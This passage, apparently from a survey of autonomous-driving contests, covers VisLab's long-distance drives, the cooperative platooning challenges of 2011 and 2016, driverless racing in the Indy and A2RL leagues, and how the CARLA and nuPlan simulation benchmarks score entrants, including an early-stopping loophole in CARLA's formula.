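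Bertozzi and colleagues report 191 autonomous runs on 61 days, covering 8,244 km at an average of 38 km/h. That is 63% of a 13,000 km route, but VisLab's *About VIAC* gives the distance covered as 15,926 km, which would lower the share to 52%. The higher total may include detours and demonstrations. The reported average of 77 km per run cannot be right for all 191 runs, because 8,244 km divided by 191 is only 43 km. Run length is a poor measure of the software, since most runs ended when the battery was empty.

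The followers drove whole runs by themselves on motorways and well-kept roads. Cities were hardest, because stop-and-go traffic overheated the brake actuator, GPS signals were weak, and other drivers cut in between the two vans. In the worst traffic, a person had to drive the follower as well. The summer heat also overheated some of the vision hardware. VisLab's engineers said they had to switch off the automation for only about 20 km, but that figure can't include the days when border checks, paperwork or technical faults prevented any autonomous driving. It is also little evidence of how well the followers could navigate, since the driver in front took care of that.

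The engineers also found that obeying traffic law could be dangerous when other drivers did not. A van turning right might hit a car that was illegally overtaking on that side. A van that gave way to traffic from the right could wait indefinitely at a junction where local drivers went in order of arrival. These problems could hardly have arisen in the Urban Challenge, where the human drivers were professionals.

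### Thirteen kilometres through Parma

In the Public Road Urban Driverless-Car Test (PROUD), VisLab's car BRAiVE drove without a vehicle to follow. It set off from the university campus at 11 a.m. on Friday 12 July 2013 and drove 13 km to the town centre in ordinary traffic. It covered 10.6 km on fast dual carriageways, mostly at 60 to 70 km/h, 1.7 km in town and 0.7 km on rural roads. The car joined and left the fast roads and handled roundabouts, junctions, pedestrian crossings, tunnels and traffic lights. Nobody had to intervene. Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *On the road* gives the distance as about 30 km, which may include the way back.

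The accounts also differ on whether anyone was in the driver's seat. Broggi and colleagues report that a human operator sat there, ready to take control. VisLab's *Proud Car Test 2013* says that the seat was empty, but that a passenger had a brake pedal and people in a following vehicle could stop the car by radio. Both could be true if the operator left the seat for part of the drive. The difference matters because BRAiVE had no emergency manoeuvre for a failed sensor or computer and could only alert the driver.

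BRAiVE used a free online map to which the team had added crossings, traffic lights and guard rails. Satellite positioning guided it for less than half the distance, and for the rest it relied on lane markings and barriers. It stopped completely before every roundabout or merge, and at roundabouts it set off only after detecting no moving obstacle for 0.8 seconds. The cameras that detected traffic from behind were reliable only up to 35 metres. A car at 70 km/h covers that distance in 1.8 seconds, which leaves very little time to pull away from a standstill. With the sun behind the approaching traffic, the cameras detected fewer than half the vehicles. Broggi and colleagues also list large, fast roundabouts as an unsolved problem. The drive included no rain, fog or snow.

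VIAC and PROUD had no competitors, so neither could show whether VisLab's vehicles were better than anyone else's. A demonstration can still show how far a vehicle gets, how often people take over and what goes wrong, and VIAC provides much better evidence on all three because it was so long. If failures come at random, a car that needs help once every 13 km on average will still complete 13 km without help 37% of the time. VisLab had also chosen and rehearsed PROUD's route, a practice Behnke had complained about in laboratory demonstrations.

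VisLab also reserved 20,000 hours on a supercomputer to rerun the VIAC trip with improved software, using about 40 terabytes of recordings, so it could compare old and new versions on the same roads. These tests were open-loop, meaning that nothing in the recordings reacts to the software's choices, as with ELROB's recordings.

### Cooperative cruise control

Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses radar to measure the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, so it reacts only once the gap has begun to change. In cooperative cruise control, the vehicle ahead also transmits its acceleration by radio. The vehicle behind can then brake almost as soon as the one ahead does. This should allow shorter gaps, which would let the same road carry more traffic and reduce each vehicle's fuel use.

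The gap a car tries to keep depends on its speed. Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Automated Maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge*, define it as:

desired gap = r + h × v

Here r is the distance to keep at a standstill, h is a time gap and v is the car's own speed. In 2011 the contest set r at 20 metres and h at 0.6 seconds, which gives a following distance of 33 metres at 80 km/h.

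In a simplified version of the controller, the car works out a target acceleration from three terms:

target = k₁ × e + k₂ × (rate of change of e) + a_ahead

The error e is the measured gap minus the desired gap, k₁ and k₂ are constants, and a_ahead is the acceleration that the predecessor transmits. The car's own acceleration approaches the target with a time constant of h seconds. Without the last term, this is ordinary adaptive cruise control.

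#### String stability

A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. One way to test this is to divide the size of each vehicle's speed fluctuations by the size of those of the vehicle ahead. The ratio must not exceed 1 at any frequency of fluctuation.

Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls by 5 km/h every 16 seconds. The followers are identical cars that respond perfectly, the radio has no delay, the time gap is 0.6 seconds, and the constants are k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.7. Each follower's speed then swings 1.19 times as much as that of the car ahead without the radio term, and 0.97 times as much with it.

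| Car | Swing without radio | Swing with radio |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5.0 km/h | 5.0 km/h |
| 1st follower | 5.9 km/h | 4.9 km/h |
| 5th follower | 11.8 km/h | 4.4 km/h |
| 10th follower | 27.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Each car without radio overreacts by only a fifth to speed changes in the car ahead, but these overreactions compound along the line. If the traffic averages 28 km/h, the tenth follower repeatedly comes to a stop even though the leader never drops below 23 km/h.

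Real radios and engines have delays, so even cooperative control needs a minimum time gap between vehicles. In the simulations in *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew from one vehicle to the next at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds.

### The platooning heats of 2011

Researchers had demonstrated platoons, lines of vehicles that follow one another closely, since the 1990s. In San Diego in 1997, up to eight cars drove 6.5 metres apart at 97 km/h. Those cars were identical, but TNO, the organiser of the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge (GCDC), wanted a platoon of vehicles developed independently. Nine teams came to Helmond in May 2011, each with its own sensors and software, and none knew how the others' systems worked. *The Development of a Cooperative Heavy-Duty Vehicle for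 the GCDC 2011* describes one team's entry, a heavy truck. The motorway course was about 6 km long, according to *Drafting without Drivers* (2011), an announcement from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

The task was mainly to control speed and distance, not to steer. In each heat, two platoons drove side by side behind a lead vehicle, and roadside transmitters sent them speed limits and the state of traffic lights. Over 15 heats, the organisers assigned the vehicles to the two lanes at random. Geiger, Lauer and colleagues, in *Team AnnieWAY's entry to the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge 2011*, list three criteria:

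- **Speed:** the platoon that crossed the finish line first scored.
- **Length:** the platoon had to be as short as possible without breaking the safety distance.
- **Stability:** a measure of how strongly a vehicle passed on disturbances.

AnnieWAY, from the Karlsruhe team that had also entered the Urban Challenge, very narrowly beat Halmstad University in Sweden. For each vehicle ahead in the platoon, its software calculated the acceleration needed to follow that vehicle alone at the appropriate multiple of the safety distance, then used the lowest result. For example, if the results were 0.3 metres per second squared for the nearest car, 0.1 for the second and −2 for the third, which was braking, AnnieWAY braked at 2 immediately, before the cars in between had slowed. A little slack in the distances kept it from switching constantly between leaders.

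#### Wrong positions and broken messages

The rules required the transmitted positions to be accurate enough for a car to drive without any other sensors, but they weren't. Some cars in the next lane transmitted positions that put them directly in front of AnnieWAY, which could have made it brake hard. Before each heat, the team listed the cars in the other lane by hand so that the software would ignore them. The rules allowed this, and almost every team did it.

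A different error occurred under bridges, where a car could lose its satellite signal and its transmitted position could freeze. AnnieWAY then stopped behind that position even though the car had driven on. The team therefore added data from the radar of AnnieWAY's ordinary cruise control. Once the radar was reliably tracking a vehicle within 50 metres, the software ignored any transmitted position between AnnieWAY and that vehicle.

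The messages had no encryption, no proof of who had sent them and no check for transmission errors. Before the contest, the team tested its own software with random and slightly altered messages, and found several that crashed it or sent it into an endless loop. A malicious sender could have disabled the software of any team that had not taken precautions. Geiger and colleagues, whose team won the contest, conclude that radio is useful only as a supplement to a car's own sensors.

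### Merging, crossing and making way in 2016

The European research project i-GAME organised the second contest, in which ten teams from six countries took part. i-GAME's *Draft report on requirements specification* had focused on cars that could control both speed and steering under a driver's supervision, but the contest required only speed control, and the judges gave no advantage to cars that could also steer. Runs in which a person steered did not meet even ELROB's definition of supervised autonomous driving.

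#### Two lanes into one

In the first task, roadworks closed the left lane of a motorway, and the platoon in that lane had to merge into the platoon on the right. A roadside transmitter lowered the speed limits from 80 and 60 km/h to 40 km/h in both lanes. The organisers' own cars led both platoons and set their speeds and relative positions, so that each run began in much the same way.

Merging is difficult because the gaps add up. If five cars on the right each open another 15 metres at the same time, the fifth has to drop back 75 metres. To do that in 10 seconds, it must average 7.5 metres per second less than the leader, which is travelling at only 11 metres per second (40 km/h). Merging one car at a time avoids this but takes too long.

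The organisers therefore combined the two methods. First, all the cars on the right dropped back at once, each to make room behind a partner in the left lane, which created part of every gap with little braking. The cars on the left then completed the gaps one at a time, starting at the front. When a gap was large enough, the car behind it sent a "safe to merge" message. Its partner announced that it was changing lane, and the next car on the left could start.

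Cars could use the existing standard messages to announce their position or warn of a hazard, but not for this kind of request and reply. The organisers added a new message type, which cars sent up to 25 times a second. AnnieWAY had won in 2011 despite ignoring the formal messages for joining a platoon, but in 2016 a car could not merge properly if it ignored its partner's messages.

#### A platoon on two roads

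The second task took place at a T-junction without traffic lights. Two teams' cars on the main road and one of the organisers' cars on the side road approached at speeds that would lead to a collision if none of them adjusted. The teams' cars had to let the organisers' car through, preferably without stopping.

Ploeg and colleagues treat this as platooning too. Each car on the main road follows the car on the side road as if it were in the same lane, at a virtual gap:

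virtual gap = (S_own / S_other) × s_other − s_own − L

S is the distance from where a car enters the junction zone to where the two paths cross, s is how much of that distance the car has driven, and L is the length of the following car. If the other car has driven 36 of its 60 metres, this corresponds to 30 metres on the follower's 50-metre path. If the follower has driven 12 metres and is 4 metres long, the virtual gap is 14 metres. If the follower's target gap is 18 metres, it slows down, as it would behind a real car. Once it has passed the crossing point, it returns to ordinary cruise control.

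#### The fire engine and the result

In the third task, cars had to make way for an emergency vehicle. According to *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), this was a demonstration and did not count towards the competition. ERTICO's *Halmstad team Sweden won Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge 2016* reports that the platoon moved aside automatically for a fire engine, with a European Commission official on board.

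Halmstad won overall this time. Karlsruhe came second, according to KIT's *Success of the Karlsruhe Team in Networked Driving Competition* (2016). KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reports finishing in the top three, so it must have been third. The judges assessed technical performance, how well each team supported the others, and how its car interacted with people. *The Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (2016), by project partner Applus IDIADA, explains that the winner was meant to be the most cooperative team, the one best able to support the others, and not the most robust.

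### Scoring a car among its rivals

In Hyundai's 2021 final, a rival's software could get in a car's way, but each car could still finish without help. At Helmond, a car could show that it merged well only if another team's car made room and signalled that it had. Suppose a merge needs three cars, and each does its part correctly 90% of the time. The merge would succeed in 73% of attempts, and replacing one of the cars with a perfect one would raise this only to 81%. The judges would therefore see a gap of 8 percentage points between a good car and a perfect one, when the real gap is 10.

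Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that in 2011 a platoon's performance depended on every vehicle in it, which made one car's contribution hard to measure. Random assignment helps over many heats, because each team gets both good and bad neighbours, but 15 heats are not many. If the assignment typically shifts a team's score in one heat by 10 points, it shifts the average of 15 independent heats by 2.6 points and the difference between two teams by about 3.7. AnnieWAY's narrow lead over Halmstad may therefore have been due to luck alone.

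The stability measure is fairer because it compares a car's behavior with that of the car ahead, though a car following an erratic vehicle still gets a harder test than a car following a smooth one. The best comparison from 2011 comes from a heat in which AnnieWAY and Halmstad each drove directly behind the lead vehicle, one in each lane. Both had to respond to the same changes of speed, and neither depended on another team's data.

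Judges also need to know the cars' true positions, and a team's own messages may be wrong. In 2011, TNO tracked the vehicles with roadside video as well as by radio. Before the 2016 contest, teams could practise the tasks together by connecting their real or simulated cars to a server over the internet. The server sent out each car's radio messages and, separately, its true position and speed, so teams could check the messages for errors without seeing each other's programs.

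The organisers could have scored control more fairly by testing each team's car alone between two of the organisers' cars, with the same braking manoeuvre for everyone. But that would have removed most of what made the contest realistic. AnnieWAY, for example, needed its radar because not every car ahead transmitted the right position.

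## Full-size driverless racing

At Helmond, a team's result depended partly on its neighbours' equipment. Full-size driverless racing reduces that problem by giving every team the same car. The Indy Autonomous Challenge began in 2021 on American speedways, and the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) followed in 2024 on a Formula 1 circuit. A race track has no junctions or pedestrians, but the cars exceed 250 km/h, so small errors and delays matter a great deal.

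### The same car for every team

The Indy car is a converted single-seat racing car with six cameras, three lidars and several radars, and it has a computer where the driver would sit. The Abu Dhabi car is a 550-horsepower Super Formula car with similar equipment. Teams write only the software, whereas in the Urban Challenge a vehicle's result also depended on its equipment.

Identical cars also make some faults easier to trace. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (Betz, Betz and colleagues, 2022) describes the car of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a different university from the one behind MuCAR-3. It spun while testing for the first Indy event, and so did the car of PoliMOVE, from Milan's Politecnico. Similar failures by two different programs in the same kind of car suggested that the car was part of the cause. The organisers then adjusted the wings, suspension and turbocharger settings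 of every car.

Factors other than software still affect the comparison. Teams differ in experience, and TUM, for example, had been working on driverless racing since 2018. A part can also fail in one car and not in another.

### From a time trial to a passing contest

Thirty-one teams entered the first Indy Autonomous Challenge, and nine went on to the real cars after a series of simulated races. At Indianapolis on 23 October 2021, each car drove alone. In the first run, it had two warm-up laps and two fast laps, then had to avoid two obstacles at about 100 km/h. The obstacles were 100 metres apart on opposite sides of the straight. Of the cars that avoided them, the three with the best average lap times reached the final, where the best average over two laps won.

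TUM won the $1 million prize by averaging 66.2 seconds per lap, or about 221 km/h. The contest mainly tested speed, since the obstacles did not move and the cars passed them at less than half their racing speed.

In Las Vegas on 7 January 2022, two cars shared the track. The leader had to stay on the inside and within 5% of a set speed, while the other car had to overtake within a marked stretch. The cars swapped roles after each successful pass. The set speed started at about 100 km/h, and officials raised it once both cars had passed. The first team that failed to pass lost.

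This format gets harder until one team fails, so it can distinguish between two good cars that would both pass an easier test. It is a weak test of how well a car predicts a rival's moves, because the rules fixed the leader's speed and position. TUM's software could treat the other car's speed and line as constant.

### How the Munich software drives

#### Locating the car

On the open speedways, the software combined data from two satellite receivers and motion sensors to update the car's position 100 times a second. It also needed a map of the track's tilt, which reached 20 degrees in the Las Vegas turns, because tilt affects the measured sideways acceleration.

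Satellite reception was poor on parts of the Abu Dhabi circuit, so there the software located the car by matching lidar and radar points to a 3D map that the team had made beforehand (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026, *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*). This method was about as accurate as corrected satellite positioning.

#### Detecting and tracking rivals

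The Indy software first removed lidar points from the ground and outside the track, which in one example cut 74,302 points to 11,995. A neural network then detected racing cars. It could recognise only those, so a second program grouped nearby points into objects of any kind, such as debris. Radar measured other cars' relative speed directly and had the longest range on the straights.

A camera image does not contain distance, so the software calculated it from the known height of a racing car:

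distance = f × h / n

Here f is the camera's focal length, h is the car's real height and n is its height in the image. For example, if the focal length were 2,000 pixels, a car 1 metre high that appears 20 pixels tall would be 100 metres away. If the software measured 19 pixels instead, the estimate would be about 105 metres, so the method is imprecise at long range.

The tracker matched each new detection to a nearby object it was already following. Between detections, it predicted the object's position by assuming a constant speed and rate of turn. It stopped tracking an object after too many missed detections.

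#### Predicting them

For Abu Dhabi, the team assumed that rivals would follow roughly the fastest line. If a car was 40% of the way from that line to the edge of the track, the software predicted that it would stay at 40%. It scaled the car's speed in the same way. If a car was far from the expected line, such as when overtaking, the software predicted that it would stay the same distance from the edge.

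#### Planning at the limit of grip

Grip can vary by 50% around a track, so the Abu Dhabi software divided the circuit into cells and gave each one a multiplier:

a_max = θ × a_model

Here a_model is the highest acceleration that a model of the car allows, and θ is the multiplier for that cell. For example, if the model allows 20 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration in a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the car can take the bend at 31.6 metres per second. If θ is 0.8, the limit falls to 16 metres per second squared and the speed to 28.3 metres per second.

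The planner generated many possible paths for the next 4 seconds. It discarded those that left the track, broke a speed limit, turned too tightly or needed too much grip. Then it scored the rest, mostly for closeness to the fastest line and distance from other cars. It could choose a path that slightly exceeded the grip limit to prevent a collision.

The team set the multipliers largely by hand, raising the limits corner by corner in testing. The multipliers also compensated for weaknesses in the steering software, so a low value did not always mean a slippery surface.

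#### Following the path

In the Indy car, the controller could smooth the planned path within a safe corridor rather than follow it exactly. It left extra room further ahead, where the car's position was less certain.

In Las Vegas, the slower lidar method took an average of 305 milliseconds from sensor to command, and the steering and brakes added about 60 milliseconds. At its top speed of 74 metres per second (266 km/h), the car travelled 27 metres during the combined delay. Betz and colleagues found that a more detailed model could make the car drive worse if the extra computing delayed its reactions.

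### Two spins

Before the Indianapolis event, TUM's car spun in a bend at about 220 km/h. New turbocharger settings had made the engine's power surge and fade. Just before the spin, the software also missed several satellite position updates. When the signal returned, the car's estimated position jumped sideways, and the controller steered harder to get back to its path. The rear tyres lost grip. The software could not correct a slide because it steered only to keep the car close to its path.

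TUM lost the Las Vegas final to PoliMOVE because of the second spin. TUM had just overtaken at up to 266 km/h and was leading at the next speed when PoliMOVE drew alongside on the outside. Reflections delayed the lidar data by 200 milliseconds, in which time a car at that speed moves about 15 metres. The new detection was too far from the tracked car for the software to match them, so the software registered a second car.

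The tracker kept the old entry and moved it inwards until it overlapped TUM's own car. The planner steered the car sharply right to avoid this nonexistent obstacle. It had calculated the available grip for a banked left-hand turn, but the car was on a straight that sloped the wrong way for a right turn, and the car spun.

The team had known about each of these weaknesses and accepted them as compromises, and none had stopped the car before. Testing one component at a time would probably not have revealed the danger, because the spin took a late measurement, a tracking error and a wrong grip limit occurring together.

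### Races with more than two cars

TUM went on to win several more Indy events, TUM (2025) reports, but the largest races have been in the Abu Dhabi league.

| Event | Cars together in the final | Winner | Reported top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis, October 2021 | 1 | TUM | 241 km/h |
| Las Vegas, January 2022 | 2 | PoliMOVE | 266 km/h |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2024 | 4 | TUM | About 250 km/h |
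| Abu Dhabi, November 2025 | 6 | TUM | About 250 km/h |
| Imola, September 2026 | 5 | Kinetiz | 252 km/h |

Eight teams competed for $2.25 million in 2024. The event had a time trial, duels between two cars and a four-car final. The cars started on cold tyres, which grip poorly, and nobody could help them during a session.

In one duel, TUM's car hit its rival. TUM's software had predicted that the rival would head for the inside of the bend, but the rival braked earlier than expected. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that predicting a single path for each rival is not enough, partly because a rival's choice depends on what their own car does. They had also tested their software in simulated races only against copies of itself, so they suggest a simulator that all teams share.

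TUM started the final in third place and won it with a pass on the inside of a bend, helped by a model of how its tyres warmed up. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside A2RL’s milestone finale. The moment autonomous racing became a true sport* refers to a single-car finish, so TUM's rivals presumably dropped out.

The 2025 final was a 20-lap race between six cars. *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*, an article from TUM's robotics institute, MIRMI, reports that the Unimore team from Modena overtook TUM after the second lap. TUM's car followed closely for several laps, but its software had trouble choosing the right moment to pass. Then both cars came up behind a very slow one. Unimore hit it, and TUM got past on the inside and won.

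A similar collision decided the league's first race abroad, held over 12 laps at Imola, Italy, on 5 September 2026. *A2RL holds Europe’s first multi-car autonomous race at Imola* (Awan, 2026) reports that TUM's car had a technical problem before the start and returned to the pits. Unimore led until a fault stopped its car on the track, and PoliMOVE, less than a second behind, ran into it. Kinetiz, a team from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, then took the lead and won by 11 seconds.

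Kinetiz qualified 2.9 seconds a lap slower than Unimore, according to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026). It won after the three faster qualifiers all dropped out, so the win is evidence of reliability and some luck more than speed. The season was due to end in Abu Dhabi, but no result seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Real races are too few and too varied to show whether a software change helped. *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence (2026)* therefore combines runs in the league's real cars with simulation, where researchers can repeat an encounter with a rival or reproduce a failure.

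### Against human drivers

The league also compares its cars with professional drivers, mainly the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat. In 2024 the best driverless cars were 10 seconds a lap slower than Kvyat, according to *(hu)Man vs. Machine (2026)*. In 2025 Kvyat's best lap took 57.57 seconds and the best lap by TUM's car took about 59.1 seconds, a gap the league puts at 1.58 seconds.

The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest, because the 2025 lap was much shorter. TUM's best qualifying lap in 2024 took 119 seconds. If Kvyat's took about 109, the gap fell from roughly 9% of the lap time to just under 3% in 19 months, which is still a large improvement.

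The 2025 duel had a rolling start, with Kvyat 10 seconds behind and ten laps to catch up, according to City AM. Fast Company Middle East reports that TUM's car finished less than a second ahead, so without the head start it would have lost by about 9 seconds. Its real deficit may have been larger, since Kvyat closed the gap quickly and may then have had to slow down behind the car.

Some descriptions of the result are too generous. TUM wrote that AI had matched a professional driver for the first time, and Kvyat spoke of "fractions of a second" in RACER's *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing* (2025). TUM's team leader, Simon Sagmeister, acknowledged a remaining gap to the best human performance.

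At Imola in 2026, the fastest driverless test lap came within 0.85 seconds of a lap by Juju Noda, a Super Formula driver, a gap of less than 1% of the lap time. This may reflect better software, but the gap is not directly comparable with the gap to Kvyat because they are different drivers.

### Racing and road safety

Hoffmann and colleagues present racing as a way to improve road safety. The best argument for this is that software that can brake and steer at the limit of the tyres' grip may avoid a crash in an emergency. An ordinary car on a wet road can reach that limit at a modest speed. Short delays and backup sensors are also useful on any road, as is the emergency path to a standstill that the Indy software sent the controller with every normal plan.

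However, these races omit much of road driving. The software relies on detailed maps of a closed circuit and is designed to encounter almost nothing but racing cars. It does not have to recognise a child near a kerb or give way at a junction. By contrast, Hyundai's 2021 race in Seoul, run at far lower speeds, required cars to obey traffic law. The racing cars have also had little practice in rain. The five teams at Imola completed only 38 wet-weather laps between them in testing.

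Hoffmann and colleagues point out that racing also penalises overly cautious driving, whereas a road car should slow down when its software is unsure what another vehicle will do. At 70 metres per second, a car one second behind another is 70 metres back, but it needs 122 metres to stop even if it brakes at 20 metres per second squared. The 70-metre gap is sensible for a racing car that hopes to overtake, but it leaves too little room if the car in front stops suddenly, as Unimore's did.

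Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest that beating a Formula 1 champion would increase trust in self-driving cars. It might, but that trust would be misplaced if people took the win as evidence of how the cars would handle town traffic. A more useful test would measure how often an ordinary car on a wet test track avoided a sudden obstacle with and without the racing software's control methods. The Munich team has published much of its code, so other researchers could try this.

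## Contests in simulation and on recorded driving data

Researchers working on road cars already have the kind of shared simulators that the Munich racing team wanted, along with public recordings of real driving. Many of their contests now take place entirely on computers.

One reason to hold contests in simulation is cost. An entrant in the contest on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, needs no car and only has to upload a program, which CARLA runs free of charge up to 20 times a month for each team. Another reason is repeatability. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) describes the lack of reproducible road scenarios as a big challenge for research on planning. In a simulator, organisers can test every program with the same pedestrian at the same moment. They can also test each program in hundreds of situations, including some too dangerous to stage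 with real cars.

In 2012 researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago released KITTI, the best-known early benchmark. It used recordings from the cameras, lidar and satellite receiver of the Karlsruhe car AnnieWAY and, like the Chinese perception test of 2018, tested only perception. Programs had to estimate distances from pairs of images, work out the car's own movement, and detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The organisers kept the correct answers for the test images secret and ranked the entries on a public website.

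### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Organisers can also use recordings to test planning. In an open-loop test, the program plans a path from a recorded situation, and the organisers measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The program then gets the next recorded situation, whatever it planned. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the plan, and the program has to plan again from the resulting situation.

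Suppose a driver passes a row of parked cars, leaving 50 cm of space. A program plans one second at a time, and each plan drifts 10 cm towards the parked cars. An open-loop test puts the car back on the driver's path every second, so the error never exceeds 10 cm and the program gets an excellent score. In a closed-loop test, each plan starts where the last one ended, so the errors add up and the car scrapes a parked car after five seconds. A better program would steer back towards the driver's path, but an open-loop test cannot show whether a program can do this.

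Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe an example from real data in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Their learned planner chose the same lane as the human driver, so it scored well in the open-loop test. In simulation, its errors began to compound after half a second, and it eventually left the road. A rule-based planner scored poorly in the open-loop test because it chose a different lane, but it stayed on the road throughout.

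### The CARLA driving score

CARLA's contest is closed-loop. The program receives simulated camera images, lidar points and other sensor data, and drives set routes through towns, suburbs and countryside, sometimes in rain, fog or darkness. The waypoints may be hundreds of metres apart, as at ELROB. The score for each route is:

driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route that the car completed. P is a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The final result is the average over all routes.

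The calculation of P depends on the version. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the coefficients of all infractions together. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in force since March 2025, adds them up:

version 2.0: P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

version 2.1: P = 1 / (1 + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

| Infraction | Version 2.0 (p) | Version 2.1 (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
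| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Staying blocked in a scenario for 4 minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

A low coefficient therefore means a heavy penalty in version 2.0 and a light one in version 2.1. Both versions also penalise driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, and neither gives credit for distance driven off the road.

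A car that completes a route but hits another vehicle once and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42 under version 2.0 and 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 47.6 under version 2.1. The two versions give nearly the same score for a single infraction, but they diverge as infractions accumulate. This difference was important because the official routes in version 2.0 were 7 to 10 km long and full of difficult scenarios, and early entrants scored less than 10 out of 100.

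#### When it pays to stop

CARLA changed its scoring formula because entrants had found that they could score higher by not finishing the route. A program could avoid further penalties by deliberately ending its run, for example by standing still for 180 simulated seconds. A hypothetical car that ran one red light in every tenth of the route could stop early to avoid the penalties it would have received on the rest of the route.

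| Share of route driven | Red lights run | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 3 | **10.3** | 13.6 |
| 60% | 6 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 2.8 | **20.0** |

Under version 2.0 the car scores highest by giving up after 30% of the route, while under version 2.1 it scores more by driving on. The new formula still leaves some incentive to stop early. A car that has driven 90% of a route without a mistake has 90 points, but if it runs a red light in the last tenth it ends with 71, so a program that could predict the violation would do better to stop.

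CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions. It does not seem to have announced a winner for 2025 or 2026.

### The nuPlan contest of 2023

CARLA's roads and traffic are artificial. The company Motional based its nuPlan benchmark on 1,282 hours of real driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) explain that the contest averaged the scores from one open-loop test and two closed-loop tests. Other road users repeated their recorded movements in the first closed-loop test, and other vehicles reacted in the second.

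The closed-loop score multiplies a set of penalties by a weighted average. Leaving the road or causing a collision with another vehicle reduces the score to zero. The average weights keeping clear of possible collisions at 5, progress at 5, obeying the speed limit at 4 and comfort at 2. A car that makes 80% of the expected progress and brakes uncomfortably but does everything else right scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 16 = 0.81.

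#### A winner made mostly of rules

Dauner and colleagues won with an overall score of 0.895, ahead of 24 competitors, many of which relied on learned planners. The next three teams scored 0.875, 0.848 and 0.829. The winning program built on the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following traffic that is more than 20 years old:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the target gap. The engineer chooses a and δ. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared, δ is 4, and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target speed of 15 metres per second and a target gap of 20 metres. The car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared when the actual gap is 40 metres and slows gently when it is 20 metres.

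The winning program applied this rule with five target speeds on each of three lines, the lane centre and a metre to either side, which gave it 15 candidate paths. It simulated four seconds of driving along each, with all other road users keeping the same speed and direction, and chose the path with the best score. If the simulation of that path showed a collision within two seconds, the program braked hard instead.

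The program also had a learned part, which adjusted only the points more than two seconds ahead. Dauner and colleagues tested the program with and without the learned part, along with several other programs, on 1,118 scenarios. All scores are out of 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
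| Small network, blind to other road users | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model alone | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Winner without its learned part | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Winner with its learned part | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The best open-loop score, apart from that of the recorded path itself, went to a small network that received only the lane centre and the car's own recent movement. It had no information about other vehicles or pedestrians, so it would be unsafe to let it drive. Dauner and colleagues conclude that open-loop and closed-loop scores were negatively correlated. When they made the Intelligent Driver Model accelerate more gently, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop scores fell to 66 and 54.

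The winning entry's learned component did not change how the car drove, because nuPlan's controller used only the first two seconds of each plan. But it doubled the entry's open-loop score, which raised its average across the three tests from 76 to 90. Without that component, the entry would have driven the same way but probably missed the top four.

#### Whose rules the traffic followed

Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that the reacting vehicles also followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which may have favoured planners built on the same assumptions. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the rule-based planners did just as well when the traffic only repeated the recording.

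The simulated traffic was still too simple, because each vehicle responded only to the one ahead and so interacted poorly with others at junctions. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced this rule with a model trained on real traffic, which produced more varied and human-like movements. In this traffic, learned planners did better relative to rule-based ones than they had before. The 2023 victory is therefore good evidence against judging planners by open-loop scores, but weaker evidence that hand-written rules handle people better than learned planners do.

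### NAVSIM, between the two kinds of test

Programs in nuPlan received the exact positions of all road users around the car, so the contest did not test perception. NAVSIM, a later benchmark based on the same kind of recordings, gives programs real sensor data instead. Using real sensor data makes closed-loop testing difficult, because no camera images exist for positions off the recorded path.

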